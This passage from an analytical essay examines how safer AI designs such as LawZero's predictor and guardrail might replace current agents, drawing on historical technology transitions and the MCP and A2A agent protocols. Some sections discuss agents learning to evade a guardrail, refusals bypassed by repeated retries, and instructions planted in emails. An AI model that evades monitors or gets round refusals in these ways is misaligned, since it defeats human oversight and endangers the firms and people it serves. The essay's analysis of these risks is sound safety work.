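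No law requires firms to replace current agent designs by a certain date. Governments could not sensibly name a replacement yet, but they could limit harm and let developers decide how to meet the limit, as the Clean Air Act did for car exhaust. Exhaust limits were fairly simple to apply because an inspector could measure the gases from each type of car. No one has a comparably reliable test for the chance that an agent will cause a rare catastrophe, so a limit on that risk would be hard to enforce.

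Compatibility depends on the design. A guardrail or a safer agent could probably use many of the wholesaler's existing connections, but a predictor that takes no action is more like a new refrigerant that needs a new refrigerator.

AI also only partly meets the condition of a concentrated industry. A few companies train the leading models, and a change in their methods could reach thousands of customers at once. But those companies profit from the existing agents, and the safer design comes from a small outsider. DuPont, by contrast, sold the product it was giving up and expected to sell the substitute too. AI developers would have a similar incentive only if they could use LawZero's method. Bengio has already published the mathematics, which may help as the release of the match and coupler patents did.

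Harm from agents is now visible enough that Bengio cited the year's incidents when he reorganised LawZero's programme. But it is still harder to trace that harm to a design than it was to trace phossy jaw to white phosphorus. When an agent pays the wrong supplier, the cause may be its training, its instructions or the permissions the firm gave it, and only a problem with its training would be a reason to want a different kind of AI.

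Starting with new units is probably the easiest condition to meet, since firms are still finding new uses for agents. The wholesaler could keep its invoice agent and try a safer design for its next project, such as checking supplier contracts. But Android became safer partly because engineers kept removing flaws from old code that otherwise changed little. An old agent may not improve in the same way, because its vendor can replace the underlying model and its owner can give it access to more accounts. The wholesaler would therefore have to watch the old agent closely or set a date to retire it.

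### How much faster software might change

Displacement may be faster for AI than the six cases suggest. Suppose each old unit has the same chance of being retired in any year, and every replacement is the safer kind. If the average life is *L* years, the share of old units left after *t* years is *e*^(−*t* / *L*). With an average life of 15 years, plausible for a refrigerator, about 51% would remain after ten years. If an AI agent lasted two years on average, only about 8% would remain after five.

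AI can now also rewrite some software very quickly. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes converting Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. AI agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days, then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped it from compiling, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Willison (2026) found signs in Anthropic's coding agent that the new version was already running on users' machines. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used one of its unreleased models, so an interested party ran this test under favourable conditions.

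Google has also used AI to replace old code, in this case by translating the image library giflib into Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version kept the library's speed, but people still had to oversee the translation. Differential fuzzing runs the old and new programs on the same large set of generated inputs and looks for differences in what they do. In both rewrites, developers could compare the new program with an existing one. A safer agent would sometimes have to behave differently from the old agent on purpose, so a mismatch might be an improvement, and a person would have to decide whether it was.

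Writing new software quickly also doesn't guarantee that users will get it. In November 2026, Google fixed a critical flaw in an Android C++ file with a copyright notice from 2017, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). About 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive such fixes. An agent that runs on its vendor's servers avoids this problem because the vendor can update every customer at once. An agent that a firm has installed and adapted may stay in use much longer.

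Faster software would also do little to speed up a switch from an agent to a predictor, because the wholesaler would still have to hire and train clerks.

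## Converters and backward compatibility as a route to replacement

Google could add Rust to Android one component at a time because it had tools that connected Rust to the existing C++ code. Those tools worked as a converter, which economists also call a gateway technology. With a good converter, firms could adopt a safer AI design without first giving up what they had built around their current agents, but a converter can also help keep the old system in use.

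### The rotary converter

The idea comes from the history of electricity. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991), the French version of a 1988 article, examines how alternating current replaced direct current in the American power industry between 1890 and 1910.

Thomas Edison's first power stations supplied direct current at about 110 volts, which was economical only within a mile or so of the station. The power a wire loses as heat rises with the square of the current, so delivering the same power at ten times the voltage, with a tenth of the current, cuts the loss to a hundredth. Alternating current was much better over long distances because transformers could raise and lower its voltage cheaply, and nothing comparable existed for direct current. But city centres already had cables, lifts and motors built for direct current.

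The rotary converter, patented in 1887, was a spinning machine that turned alternating current into direct current. With it, a utility could generate alternating current at one large station, send it across the city at high voltage and convert it at a substation in the old district. Customers kept their motors, and the utility could close the small local station.

Berg (1988) points out in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry* that the converter worked in both directions between alternating and direct current, but still favored alternating current. Direct current lost the protection of its installed base, while alternating current kept its advantage over long distances. A converter therefore helps a newcomer that is better at something buyers will pay for. It would do little for a safer agent that cost firms more and mainly benefited outsiders.

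The converter also kept old equipment in use. Consolidated Edison did not cut off its last direct-current customer in Manhattan until 2007. A few old lift motors were harmless, but unsafe agents with access to bank accounts might do harm even if only a few stayed in use.

### Compatible and incompatible newcomers

The first colour television standard in the United States was incompatible with existing sets. In 1950 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose a system from the broadcaster CBS that sent red, green and blue pictures in quick succession, at a rate those sets could not follow. When regular broadcasts began in June 1951, Americans owned more than ten million black-and-white sets, and none could show the programmes without an adapter. CBS stopped the broadcasts after about four months, when the government asked it to save materials for the Korean War.

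RCA, which made television sets, favoured a signal containing an ordinary black-and-white picture and separate colour information that old sets ignored. The FCC reversed its decision in 1953 and adopted a standard of this kind. Colour sets were expensive, and it took until the early 1970s for half of American homes to have one. But broadcasters did not have to wait for viewers to buy new sets, because they could transmit in colour without losing anyone who still had an old one.

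In 1945 the FCC moved FM radio to different frequencies, which made half a million receivers obsolete, according to Berg. Incompatible changes like this are easier to impose while the installed base is small, so this will get harder for governments as more firms adopt AI agents.

Around 2000, processor manufacturers were moving from 32-bit to 64-bit designs, which let programs use much more memory. Intel and Hewlett-Packard developed Itanium, a new design that ran existing programs slowly. AMD added 64-bit instructions to Intel's old design, and its chips, on sale from 2003, ran existing programs at full speed. A company could buy the new machine immediately and rewrite its software later or not at all. Intel adopted AMD's approach in 2004 and shipped its last Itanium in 2021. Incompatibility was only part of Itanium's trouble, because it was also late and its speed depended on software tools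 that proved hard to write.

The internet has been slower to change its addressing system. The original, IPv4, has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers published a replacement, IPv6, in 1995, but a device that uses only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that uses only IPv4. Anyone who adopted IPv6 therefore still needed IPv4, and gained little until others had moved too. By late 2025, between 45% and 50% of Google's users reached it over IPv6, depending on the day. That figure covers only Google users and does not measure how many websites support IPv6.

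Much of the recent growth in IPv6 use came from mobile phone companies that ran IPv6 networks and used translators to reach the IPv4 internet. But another kind of translator, network address translation, had already made it easier for companies to put off replacing IPv4. It eased the shortage of addresses by letting all the devices in a home or office share one IPv4 address.

### When a converter makes things worse

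*Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (Farrell and Saloner, 1992) models markets where users can buy converters between two technologies. It finds that markets without converters are often inefficient, but adding converters can make the outcome worse. This can happen when people who would otherwise have joined the common standard buy a converter instead, ignoring the loss to everyone else.

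Suppose 60 firms use technology A, and 40 more arrive one at a time. Each firm gains 0.1 for every firm on its own network, and the newcomers value B at 3 more than A. Without a converter, they all join A because B has no users, and every firm gets a network benefit of 10. Suppose instead that each newcomer can pay 1 for a two-way converter that provides 80% of the benefit of the other network. The newcomers then choose B and each end up with 10.8, but each of the original firms drops from 10 to 9.2. In total, the newcomers gain 32 and the original firms lose 48.

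In this example, the converter prolongs incompatibility by making it tolerable. That would be a poor result if the choice between A and B were only a matter of taste, but the split would be worthwhile if B were a safer agent and outsiders gained more than 16 from its use.

Farrell and Saloner also found that the only supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly. An agent vendor might do so by restricting exports of a customer's records or changing its interface often. Customers could respond by running two systems at once, which economists call multi-homing. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe 2011) groups multi-homing with converters as one path to compatibility. The other three are separate choices by users, negotiation in a standards body and following a leader. Running two agents would protect the wholesaler from being cut off, but the wholesaler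 would have to pay for and supervise both.

### A guardrail in front of the existing agent

A guardrail is the easiest route to safer AI for the wholesaler to try. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must get a guardrail's approval before installing a software patch. The wholesaler would have to connect its agent to the guardrail, describe in plain language what counts as harm, choose a threshold and assign someone to review blocked payments.

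It would also need a plan for what happens after an action is blocked. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and blocking a payment usually is. But if an agent has moved half the supplier records to a new system, stopping it could leave both systems unusable. They write that the designer has to provide a conservative default action for such cases.

Small risks can also add up. Suppose each of ten linked actions raises the log-odds of harm by 0.5, below the wholesaler's threshold of 2, so the guardrail allows them all. If the increases add together, they total 5, which raises a 0.1% chance of harm to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a deployment needs a separate check on the whole sequence. They suggest a risk budget that each action draws on, but leave the details to future work.

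A guardrail leaves the agent unchanged, with whatever goals its training gave it. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that a separately trained agent could learn to find mistakes in a guardrail, especially if it had data on what the guardrail had rejected. He called a completely adversarial contest "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect. Yet when a guardrail is added to another company's agent, LawZero has no control over how that agent learns.

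Making the guardrail as capable as the agent would help, but Wiblin suggested that it would roughly double the computing needed, and Bengio broadly agreed. Elsewhere in the interview, Bengio said that a guardrail needs less computing than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. Both statements can be true only if a specialised model can recognise harmful plans as well as a larger, more general agent can disguise them, which is an open question.

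LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. They may not have the guarantee Scientist AI is known for. Bengio told Wiblin that the early system would be "scrappy" and that the mathematics behind the guarantee probably wouldn't apply, because the system wouldn't meet all the conditions. He still expects it to be better than existing monitors. Wiblin added that even a less intelligent monitor might be useful if developers trained it differently from the agent, because it would be less likely to share the agent's faults.

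Even if a guardrail met every condition, the safety argument wouldn't cover the wholesaler's most ordinary worry, a thief who sends a convincing invoice. The argument covers harms that require many coordinated false answers, while the thief needs the guardrail to be wrong only once. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the harms it does cover with a mental-health chatbot that would have to get 10,000 dangerous replies past the guardrail, 100 for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

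### An agent made from a predictor

Another route is to turn the predictor into an agent by asking it about possible actions. Suppose the wholesaler wants a payment to leave by Friday, and its safety goal is that no money goes to the wrong account. The supplier's bank details have just changed. With invented figures, the predictor might return these probabilities:

| Possible action | Payment leaves by Friday | No money goes to the wrong account | Both |
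|---|---|---|---|
| Pay now | 99% | 94% | 93% |
| Phone the supplier, then pay | 97% | 99.8% | 97% |
| Do nothing | 0% | 100% | 0% |

An agent that considered only the deadline would pay now, while one that chose the action most likely to meet both the deadline and the safety goal would phone first. The wholesaler would have to write the safety goal, as well as test and reconnect the new agent.

Picking the action with the best score creates a problem that prediction alone doesn't. Suppose the agent compares 1,000 possible actions, and the predictor has a 0.1% chance of badly underestimating the danger of each. If the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one dangerous action looks safe, and a search for the highest score will tend to find it. The more thorough the search, the more likely it is to find such an action.

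In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio described two remedies. First, the predictor would estimate how reliable each of its answers is, so that the system could reject actions when the predictor was unsure about them. Second, LawZero would train the policy, which chooses actions, in the same neural network as the guardrail, and keep the policy from optimising where the guardrail is unreliable. Bengio claims that such an agent, like the predictor, would have an exponentially small chance of achieving a harmful and challenging goal. By "challenging" he means a goal that a network with random initial settings could achieve only by extraordinary luck.

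The published proof still covers only the predictor, not an agent built on it. LawZero's *Research* page lists no paper on an agentic version, but the page is incomplete, since it omits the July paper.

The proof may also not carry over unchanged, because it relies on training that contains no signal based on the consequences of the system's answers. Bengio and colleagues exclude signals based on predicted consequences as well as actual ones. If the policy is code that queries a finished predictor, the argument for the predictor's honesty still holds, but someone has to show that acting on the best score is safe. If LawZero trains the policy in the same network, that training would seem to need the kind of signal that the published proof excludes. Bengio says he has a modified training method, which may solve this, but other researchers can't check it until he publishes it.

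*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) offers a proof about a different design of agent, one that hands control to a trusted mentor when its own uncertainty suggests that pursuing its goal is risky. The paper shows that the agent's average shortfall against the best mentor shrinks towards zero over time, and that while pursuing its goal the agent will not cause any event of a given simple kind before a mentor has. The proof covers an idealised agent, and the paper leaves versions that a computer could run for later work. The proof also requires a competent mentor, which the wholesaler may lack because it has let most of its clerks go.

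*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique, argues that the design would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Misuse would certainly remain possible, because anyone who controlled the predictor could leave out the safety goal and ask only which action would achieve what they wanted. Bengio concedes that someone could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself.

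He also expects an agentic version to need about as much computing as the leading models, which LawZero could not afford by itself.

### The same interface with a safer system behind it

AMD succeeded with a new design that could take the place of an old one. A vendor of safer AI could do the same by copying an existing application programming interface (API), the agreed format for requests between programs. The wholesaler's software would then send the same requests to a different address. Tools connected through MCP, the open standard that links AI applications to tools and data, could stay in place. The wholesaler would still need to rerun old invoices as a test, because instructions written for one model may produce different results with another.

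This route depends on a working safer agent, because software that requests a payment needs a system that can make the payment, not one that only estimates probabilities. A vendor could also put a conventional agent and a guardrail behind the same interface, but the wholesaler would then still have the old design, with a guardrail added, and might not realise it.

Keeping the old connections would also keep their dangers. If the previous agent could change bank details and pay up to $50,000 without approval, so could the new one. It would still receive messages from strangers, some of which might contain instructions meant to mislead it. Bengio and colleagues expect their design to resist such attacks to some extent, because it records an instruction in an email as something the sender wrote. They do not claim to have shown this, and the method could fail if an attacker tampered with the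 system that labels the text.

An old interface may also give a safer agent no way to signal caution. When the agent declines to act, the wholesaler's software might treat the reply as an error and retry with a reworded request. If each retry had an independent 1% chance of getting a dangerous payment approved, there would be a 39% chance of approval within 50 retries. To prevent this, the software would have to treat a refusal as a valid answer and pass the case to a person.

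Designers can leave room for such changes. A standard Berg describes for connecting the parts of early microcomputers reserved some pins for uses not yet decided. An AI interface could also reserve fields for a risk estimate and a reason for refusal. Today's agents could leave them empty, and a safer system could fill them in without any firm having to rebuild its connections.

A vendor may also need permission to copy an interface. AMD, for example, had a licence to use Intel's instructions. An AI company that owned a popular interface could change it, restrict access or reserve the best features for its own agents, as Farrell and Saloner's result about sole suppliers would predict. An interface controlled by a standards body would be harder for one company to restrict in this way.

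### Whether a guardrail would keep unsafe agents in use

The main objection to starting with guardrails is that a good one could make an unsafe agent acceptable for years. Suppose the wholesaler's agent is worth 100 a year before accidents, which cost the firm 30. A safer agent would be worth 80 before accidents, which would cost 2. Switching would raise the wholesaler's net value from 70 to 78, so it would switch as soon as the safer agent arrived. But a guardrail that costs 3 and cuts accident losses to 10 raises the old agent's net value to 87. The wholesaler then has no reason to switch, even though its accidents cost five times as much as they would with the safer agent.

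Whether the guardrail reduces total accident losses depends on how long the safer agent takes to arrive. With the guardrail, losses total 100 over ten years. Without it, they are 30 a year until the safer agent arrives and 2 a year afterwards, so the totals are equal if the wait is a little under three years. The guardrail reduces losses from 160 to 100 if the wait is five years, but raises them from 48 to 100 if it is one year. Over twenty years, the break-even wait is nearly six years, because the firm spends longer with the second-best system.

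If outsiders bear the losses instead, the wholesaler would prefer the old agent, which is worth 100 to it with or without a guardrail. A law requiring guardrails would then reduce harm without delaying any voluntary switch. It could still delay a stronger law, much as fire-resistant projection rooms made it easier for cinemas to keep using nitrate film.

A guardrail could also hide the most serious risk. It might stop nearly all mistaken payments but fail against a capable agent that had learned to evade it. Firms would see fewer accidents and reasonably conclude that their agents were safe. Developers would then face less pressure to change their training methods. Berg notes a similar effect in electricity, where a converter can reduce the competitive pressure on firms to improve their incompatible systems.

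In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio replies that a guardrail reduces some of the risk now and gives LawZero time to build the agentic version. It could also help pay for that version. Bengio thinks LawZero must first show potential funders that its method makes smaller models more honest without making them less capable. A guardrail that caught real mistakes would be persuasive evidence, and it could bring in revenue.

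It would also give the safer design a place in the wholesaler's work. After a year the firm would have the predictor's estimates for 24,000 invoices and could compare them with what happened. It would already have defined harm, set thresholds and taught its staff to read the estimates. Adopting a safer agent built on the same predictor would be a much smaller step than adopting one from an unknown supplier.

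LawZero itself could learn only a limited amount from this experience. Companies often use customers' results to decide which version of a product to keep. LawZero's training rule forbids this, although Bengio and colleagues would allow developers to add the records to the data for a later training run as ordinary observations.

The reply is reasonable, but the rotary converter is a less encouraging precedent than it first appears. Every district that installed one bought more of its power from the new alternating-current stations. A firm that installs a guardrail still relies on the old agent for its work, so the guardrail is closer to the address translation that kept IPv4 in use. It would lead to replacement only if it moved some of the work to the safer design. For example, the wholesaler could send blocked payments to a safer agent once one existed, then give it more of the invoices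 as its record improved.

Bengio hopes AI companies will add the guardrail to their own monitors. This would spread it quickly, but the companies would control the connection and could decide whether a rival agent used it. A wholesaler that instead bought its guardrail separately and kept the records could replace the agent behind it without asking the agent's vendor.

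## Agent protocols and what they assume

If the wholesaler replaced the agent behind its guardrail, the new agent would still have to reach the mailbox, the accounts and the suppliers. Two open standards support such connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google created, lets one agent hand work to another. Rival companies support both, which should make it easier to replace an agent. But the standards also make every agent more useful, which may make it harder to do without agents.

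### One MCP call

*Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers* (Park, 2026) describes three participants. The host is the AI application a person uses. A server is a program that offers tools for a particular system, such as a database. A client is the part of the host that communicates with one server.

Suppose the wholesaler's accounting package has a server with two tools, one for looking up a purchase order and one for scheduling a payment. The client requests the list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-English description and the arguments it needs. The host gives these descriptions to the language model along with an invoice. The model chooses the lookup tool and fills in the order number. The client sends the request, and the server returns the order. The model then compares the order with the invoice and chooses the next step, which might be to call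 the payment tool.

A server can also request more information before it finishes. The payment tool could return a request for confirmation, and the client would then repeat the call with the answer. According to the release announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase wants to use this feature to let people confirm queries that would delete data.

### One A2A handover

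Suppose the invoice covers three pallets but only two arrived. The supplier has its own agent and publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed web address that lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The wholesaler's agent reads the card and sends a message about the missing pallet. The supplier's agent opens a task, gives it a number and reports each change of status, such as from "submitted" to "working". If it needs the delivery note, it changes the status to "input required" and waits. When it finishes, it sends the result, perhaps a credit note, and marks the task completed.

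The wholesaler's agent can check the status from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give an address where the supplier's agent can send them. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the design treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The wholesaler sees the card, the task number and the status, but not the supplier's model, tools or plan. With MCP, the wholesaler's model chooses each step, whereas with A2A it delegates the whole job.

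### How rivals came to share them

Anthropic built MCP for its own teams and released it in November 2024. A year later, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and developers had published more than 10,000 servers, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). The foundation began in December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. Anthropic gave MCP to the new foundation, and OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed projects of their own.

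IBM launched its agent protocol, ACP, in March 2025. Google launched a competing protocol, A2A, in April and donated it to the Linux Foundation in June. In August, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* (Blair and Segal, 2025) announced that IBM was merging ACP into A2A and would provide documentation to help ACP users move. IBM also joined A2A's technical steering committee, alongside Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and SAP. ACP was only five months old, so few firms can have built much on it, and the merger would probably have been harder after five years.

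Descriptions of who governs A2A differ, mainly because it has moved. In April 2026, Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) listed the Linux Foundation as its host. On 17 August, A2A moved to AAIF, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) and Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), published the same day. AAIF, which now hosts both protocols, is part of the Linux Foundation, so the older description is correct but incomplete.

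### Downloads, members and actual use

MCP's main software development kits contain ready-made code for building clients and servers. On 28 July 2026, the protocol's maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads of these kits a month. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the figure at over 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year.

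These numbers overstate how much people use MCP. Every installation of the kit counts as a download, even if nobody then uses it. A company whose test system sets up a fresh machine 200 times a day adds 6,000 downloads a month for a single product. Download counts also miss some use, because a customer can connect to a server that runs on its owner's computers without installing it. They are a better guide to growth than to the number of users.

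AAIF's membership has grown quickly too. Its launch announcement lists 49 members, although Axios repeats the foundation's later figure of "fewer than 40". The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports more than 250 members by August 2026 and 305 by 22 October, including the Royal Bank of Canada and the Gates Foundation. But joining doesn't show that an organisation relies on agents.

There is less evidence on A2A. The Linux Foundation counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier, and AAIF gave the same figure in August. AAIF also lists uses in production, such as Huawei's use of A2A for communication between its phone assistant and other apps. But the foundation does not report how many tasks agents hand over.

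Counts of A2A's bookmarks on GitHub, the website where programmers share code, differ widely. Ghumare puts the total at roughly 25,000, while Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* shows 6,198, down 70% from the previous year. The two figures would roughly agree if the foundation counts only bookmarks added in the past year, because a 70% fall to 6,198 implies about 20,700 the year before, or nearly 27,000 in total. If so, programmers' interest in A2A grew more slowly while the foundation's membership increased.

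### What 177,436 tools do

For *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub and Smithery, an online directory of MCP servers, for servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The search found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, servers with no bookmarks and pages that were not working servers left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

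A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, as when an agent searches for tickets. Reasoning tools analyse data or help to plan. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

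Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. For servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. Payment tools are still uncommon, but the number of servers offering them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Programmers account for much of this activity. Software development and other IT work made up 67% of the tools, and servers mainly for such work had 90% of the downloads. The share was about 80% on Smithery, which also counts use of servers that need no installation, so the download figures somewhat overstate programmers' share. Business management, finance and customer service, which would include the wholesaler's invoices, accounted for only 5% of server downloads. The study is good evidence that programmers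 are trying out agents that act, but much weaker evidence about other firms.

The 65% figure is also a rough estimate, because Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. Since people download whole servers, the study counts each download as one use of every tool on the server. A user who only reads, on a server with three tools that read and seven that write, adds three uses to perception and seven to action. A browser tool counts as an action tool even if the agent uses it only to read web pages. Some of the rise may therefore reflect a change in how agents read, as well as an increase in what they do.

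If each published tool is counted once, regardless of downloads, 51% read, 13% reason and 36% act. Neither count includes private tools. Stein warns that the download data may mostly reflect what developers are piloting, and that firms may keep their higher-stakes tools private.

### The July 2026 specification as a test

MCP's maintainers recently made a large change to it, so their experience is a useful test of how rigid the protocol has become.

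In the old version of MCP, a client and a remote server usually began with a handshake, after which the server could open a session and keep a record of the client. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that this worked well when one application connected to a program on the same computer. It worked badly for a company with many server machines, because each client had to keep returning to the machine that held its session record, unless all the machines shared those records.

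The version of 28 July 2026 removed the greeting and the session. Each request now contains everything the server needs to process it, so any machine can answer. If a server needs to keep data between requests, such as search results, it returns a reference that the client includes in its next request.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of changes, also lists three core features as deprecated, meaning they still work but developers should stop building on them. Roots lets a client tell a server which folders to use, Sampling lets a server ask the host's language model for text, and Logging sends a server's records to the client. A new policy requires at least 12 months between deprecating a feature and removing it. Sessions got less notice because the maintainers removed them in the same revision that introduced the policy. Developers had about ten weeks between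 the release candidate of 21 May and the final text.

Large companies adopted the new version of MCP quickly. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*, GitHub updated its server before the official release, and Cloudflare, which runs servers for many other companies, supported the new version on the first day. Anthropic was still adding support to its Claude products that day. The foundation, which has an interest in reporting success, names about a dozen companies but does not estimate what share of all servers has switched.

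Many firms did not have to move to the new version of MCP at once, because the four main development kits support both versions, so most older clients and servers can still connect. MCP therefore avoids the difficulty that slowed the spread of IPv6. But many server owners don't control every client, so their servers have to support both versions for a while.

Park expected only modest changes for servers that look something up and return it. Servers that manage browsers, shopping carts or payments would need more work because they have to keep track of what happened earlier. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes one industry facing this work. So the tools a non-agentic predictor could use are mostly the easier ones to move.

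The July revision shows that MCP is less rigid than its download figures might suggest, but it also saved money for the companies that had to implement it. GitHub, for instance, no longer has to read a database for every request. A rule that every payment must carry an estimate of harm would add costs and delays for these companies and mainly benefit others. The revision therefore gives little reason to think that AAIF's members, many of which sell agents, would adopt such a rule as readily.

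The new version does make it easier to add a guardrail. Each request to a remote server must now show the tool's name in a header, which other programs can read without opening the message. A gateway program between the client and the server could then let every lookup through and hold every payment for review. The new version also supports copying an argument, such as a payment amount, into a header, so the wholesaler could set a separate rule for payments above $10,000 without changing its agent.

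### Reading, acting and handing over

Tools that read data are as useful to a predictor as to an agent. MCP was designed for language models that choose their own tools, but any program can send a request. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* shows a call typed at a command line. The wholesaler could write a short program that looks up the order for each of its 2,000 monthly invoices and passes the invoice and order to the predictor, which would return a probability for each invoice without choosing a tool.

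An MCP server could also offer the predictor as a tool that takes a proposed payment and returns the probability that it would cause harm. But an agent could decline to call the tool, so a firm that wanted the predictor as a guardrail would have to put it in the gateway, which every payment has to pass through.

Something has to decide when to use a tool that acts, but it need not be an AI system. A clerk could press a button that sends the same payment request an agent would have sent. This partly answers an objection in the same AAIF article that an AI system without tools leaves the user to carry out its suggestions one by one. With MCP, the clerk would only have to approve each payment, and the software would do the rest. At two minutes each, 2,000 approvals would take about 67 hours a month. That is much less work than entering every invoice by hand, though the firm would still need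 someone to settle disputed deliveries. Good tools for acting could therefore make it easier to give up agents, as long as people can use the tools too.

A2A is more closely tied to agents. An early version of the A2A Protocol specification defines the server as "an agent or agentic system". A predictor could still answer questions through A2A, because a server may reply with a single message without opening a task. But this would use little of the protocol, which is mainly meant to let agents delegate work.

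A2A gives a safer agent a clear way to refuse a request. A task can end as "rejected", which is a different status from "failed", so the wholesaler's software would have a signal not to try again.

Because A2A hides how agents work internally, a supplier could replace its agent with a safer one without asking its customers to change anything. But customers could not tell from the protocol that it had done so, and so might not reward the supplier for it. Signed Agent Cards, introduced in March 2026, help prove whose agent is answering, but they do not certify how its developer trained it.

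### Easier to replace, harder to do without

The main argument that open standards help latecomers is that they reduce the number of connections needed. Connecting five AI systems to 40 business tools takes 200 separate pieces of software without a shared protocol, but 45 with one, because each system and each tool needs only its own piece. Adding a sixth system would take 40 more pieces without the protocol and one more with it. Axios reports the hope that common protocols will let firms choose providers by cost, performance or speed. A safer agent would benefit as much as any other newcomer.

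Instructions are also becoming easier to move between agents. AGENTS.md, which OpenAI contributed to AAIF, is a standard file that tells coding agents how to work on a project. By December 2025, more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it. A firm could therefore change coding agents without rewriting all of its instructions.

The large number of tools may also be a weaker barrier than it seems. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If agents can build these connections cheaply, a firm that needed different ones for a safer design might also be able to replace them cheaply.

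Open protocols don't remove every obstacle for a new agent, because vendors can still control how users find tools. Anthropic's directory for Claude lists just over 950 MCP servers, a small fraction of the public total, and Anthropic says millions of people use them every day. A new agent could connect to the same servers, but its developer would have to build a directory and persuade firms to approve the connections again.

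The counterargument is that a shared protocol makes each new tool available to every agent. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, such a protocol would work like a perfect converter, making the safer agent worth 24 from the start, compared with 20 for the existing one.

Now suppose that 5 of the 10 in network benefit comes from reading data and the other 5 from acting or dealing with other agents. A predictor whose advice people carry out is worth, say, 12 by itself and gains only the 5 from reading.

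| | At first | After the benefit from acting triples |
|---|---|---|
| Existing agent | 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 | 10 + 5 + 15 = 30 |
| Safer agent | 14 + 5 + 5 = 24 | 14 + 5 + 15 = 34 |
| Predictor, with people acting | 12 + 5 = 17 | 12 + 5 = 17 |

The safer agent stays 4 ahead of the existing one, but the predictor falls from 3 behind to 13 behind. The gap would be smaller if clerks used some of the acting tools themselves. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much of the real benefit comes from acting. The rise in downloads of action tools is consistent with a widening gap, but downloads of reading tools have also grown. In Stein's sample, total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Even if only 35% of the later downloads were of reading and reasoning tools, those tools would account for about 5 million.

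Open protocols therefore reduce lock-in to a vendor but may strengthen lock-in to the practice of letting AI act. Like easy migration, they help a safer agent displace entrenched agents more than they help a system that only predicts.

Trading partners could add to the pressure. If most of the wholesaler's suppliers used A2A, their agents would send it tasks whether or not it had an agent. Because the protocol hides what is at the other end, the wholesaler could publish an Agent Card and have clerks answer with the predictor's help. The supplier's agent would see only that the task stayed at "working" for a few hours instead of a few seconds. A2A allows for such delays, but suppliers might not accept them. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated marketplace, agents strongly favoured whoever answered first.

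## Infrastructure, spending and switching in the agent market

A supplier's agent needs a way to pay, proof of whom it works for and limits on what it may do before it can trade with a wholesaler's agent. Companies are now building these tools, which economists call complementary assets because they are made to work with a particular technology. They can lose much of their value if that technology falls out of use. A safer agent could use most of them, but a predictor that takes no action could use only some.

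### Paying, buying and proving identity

No single protocol covers every stage of an agent's purchase, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google developed with Shopify and several retailers, gives agents a standard way to browse a shop's goods and check out.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides proof that the buyer agreed to a purchase. A buyer who is present signs a record of the exact goods and price. If the buyer will be absent, they sign instructions in advance, such as "up to 50 pallets at no more than $200 each", and the agent buys when it finds a match. Only advance instructions assume that AI will act alone, so a clerk who had read a predictor's estimate could use the protocol by signing for the exact purchase.

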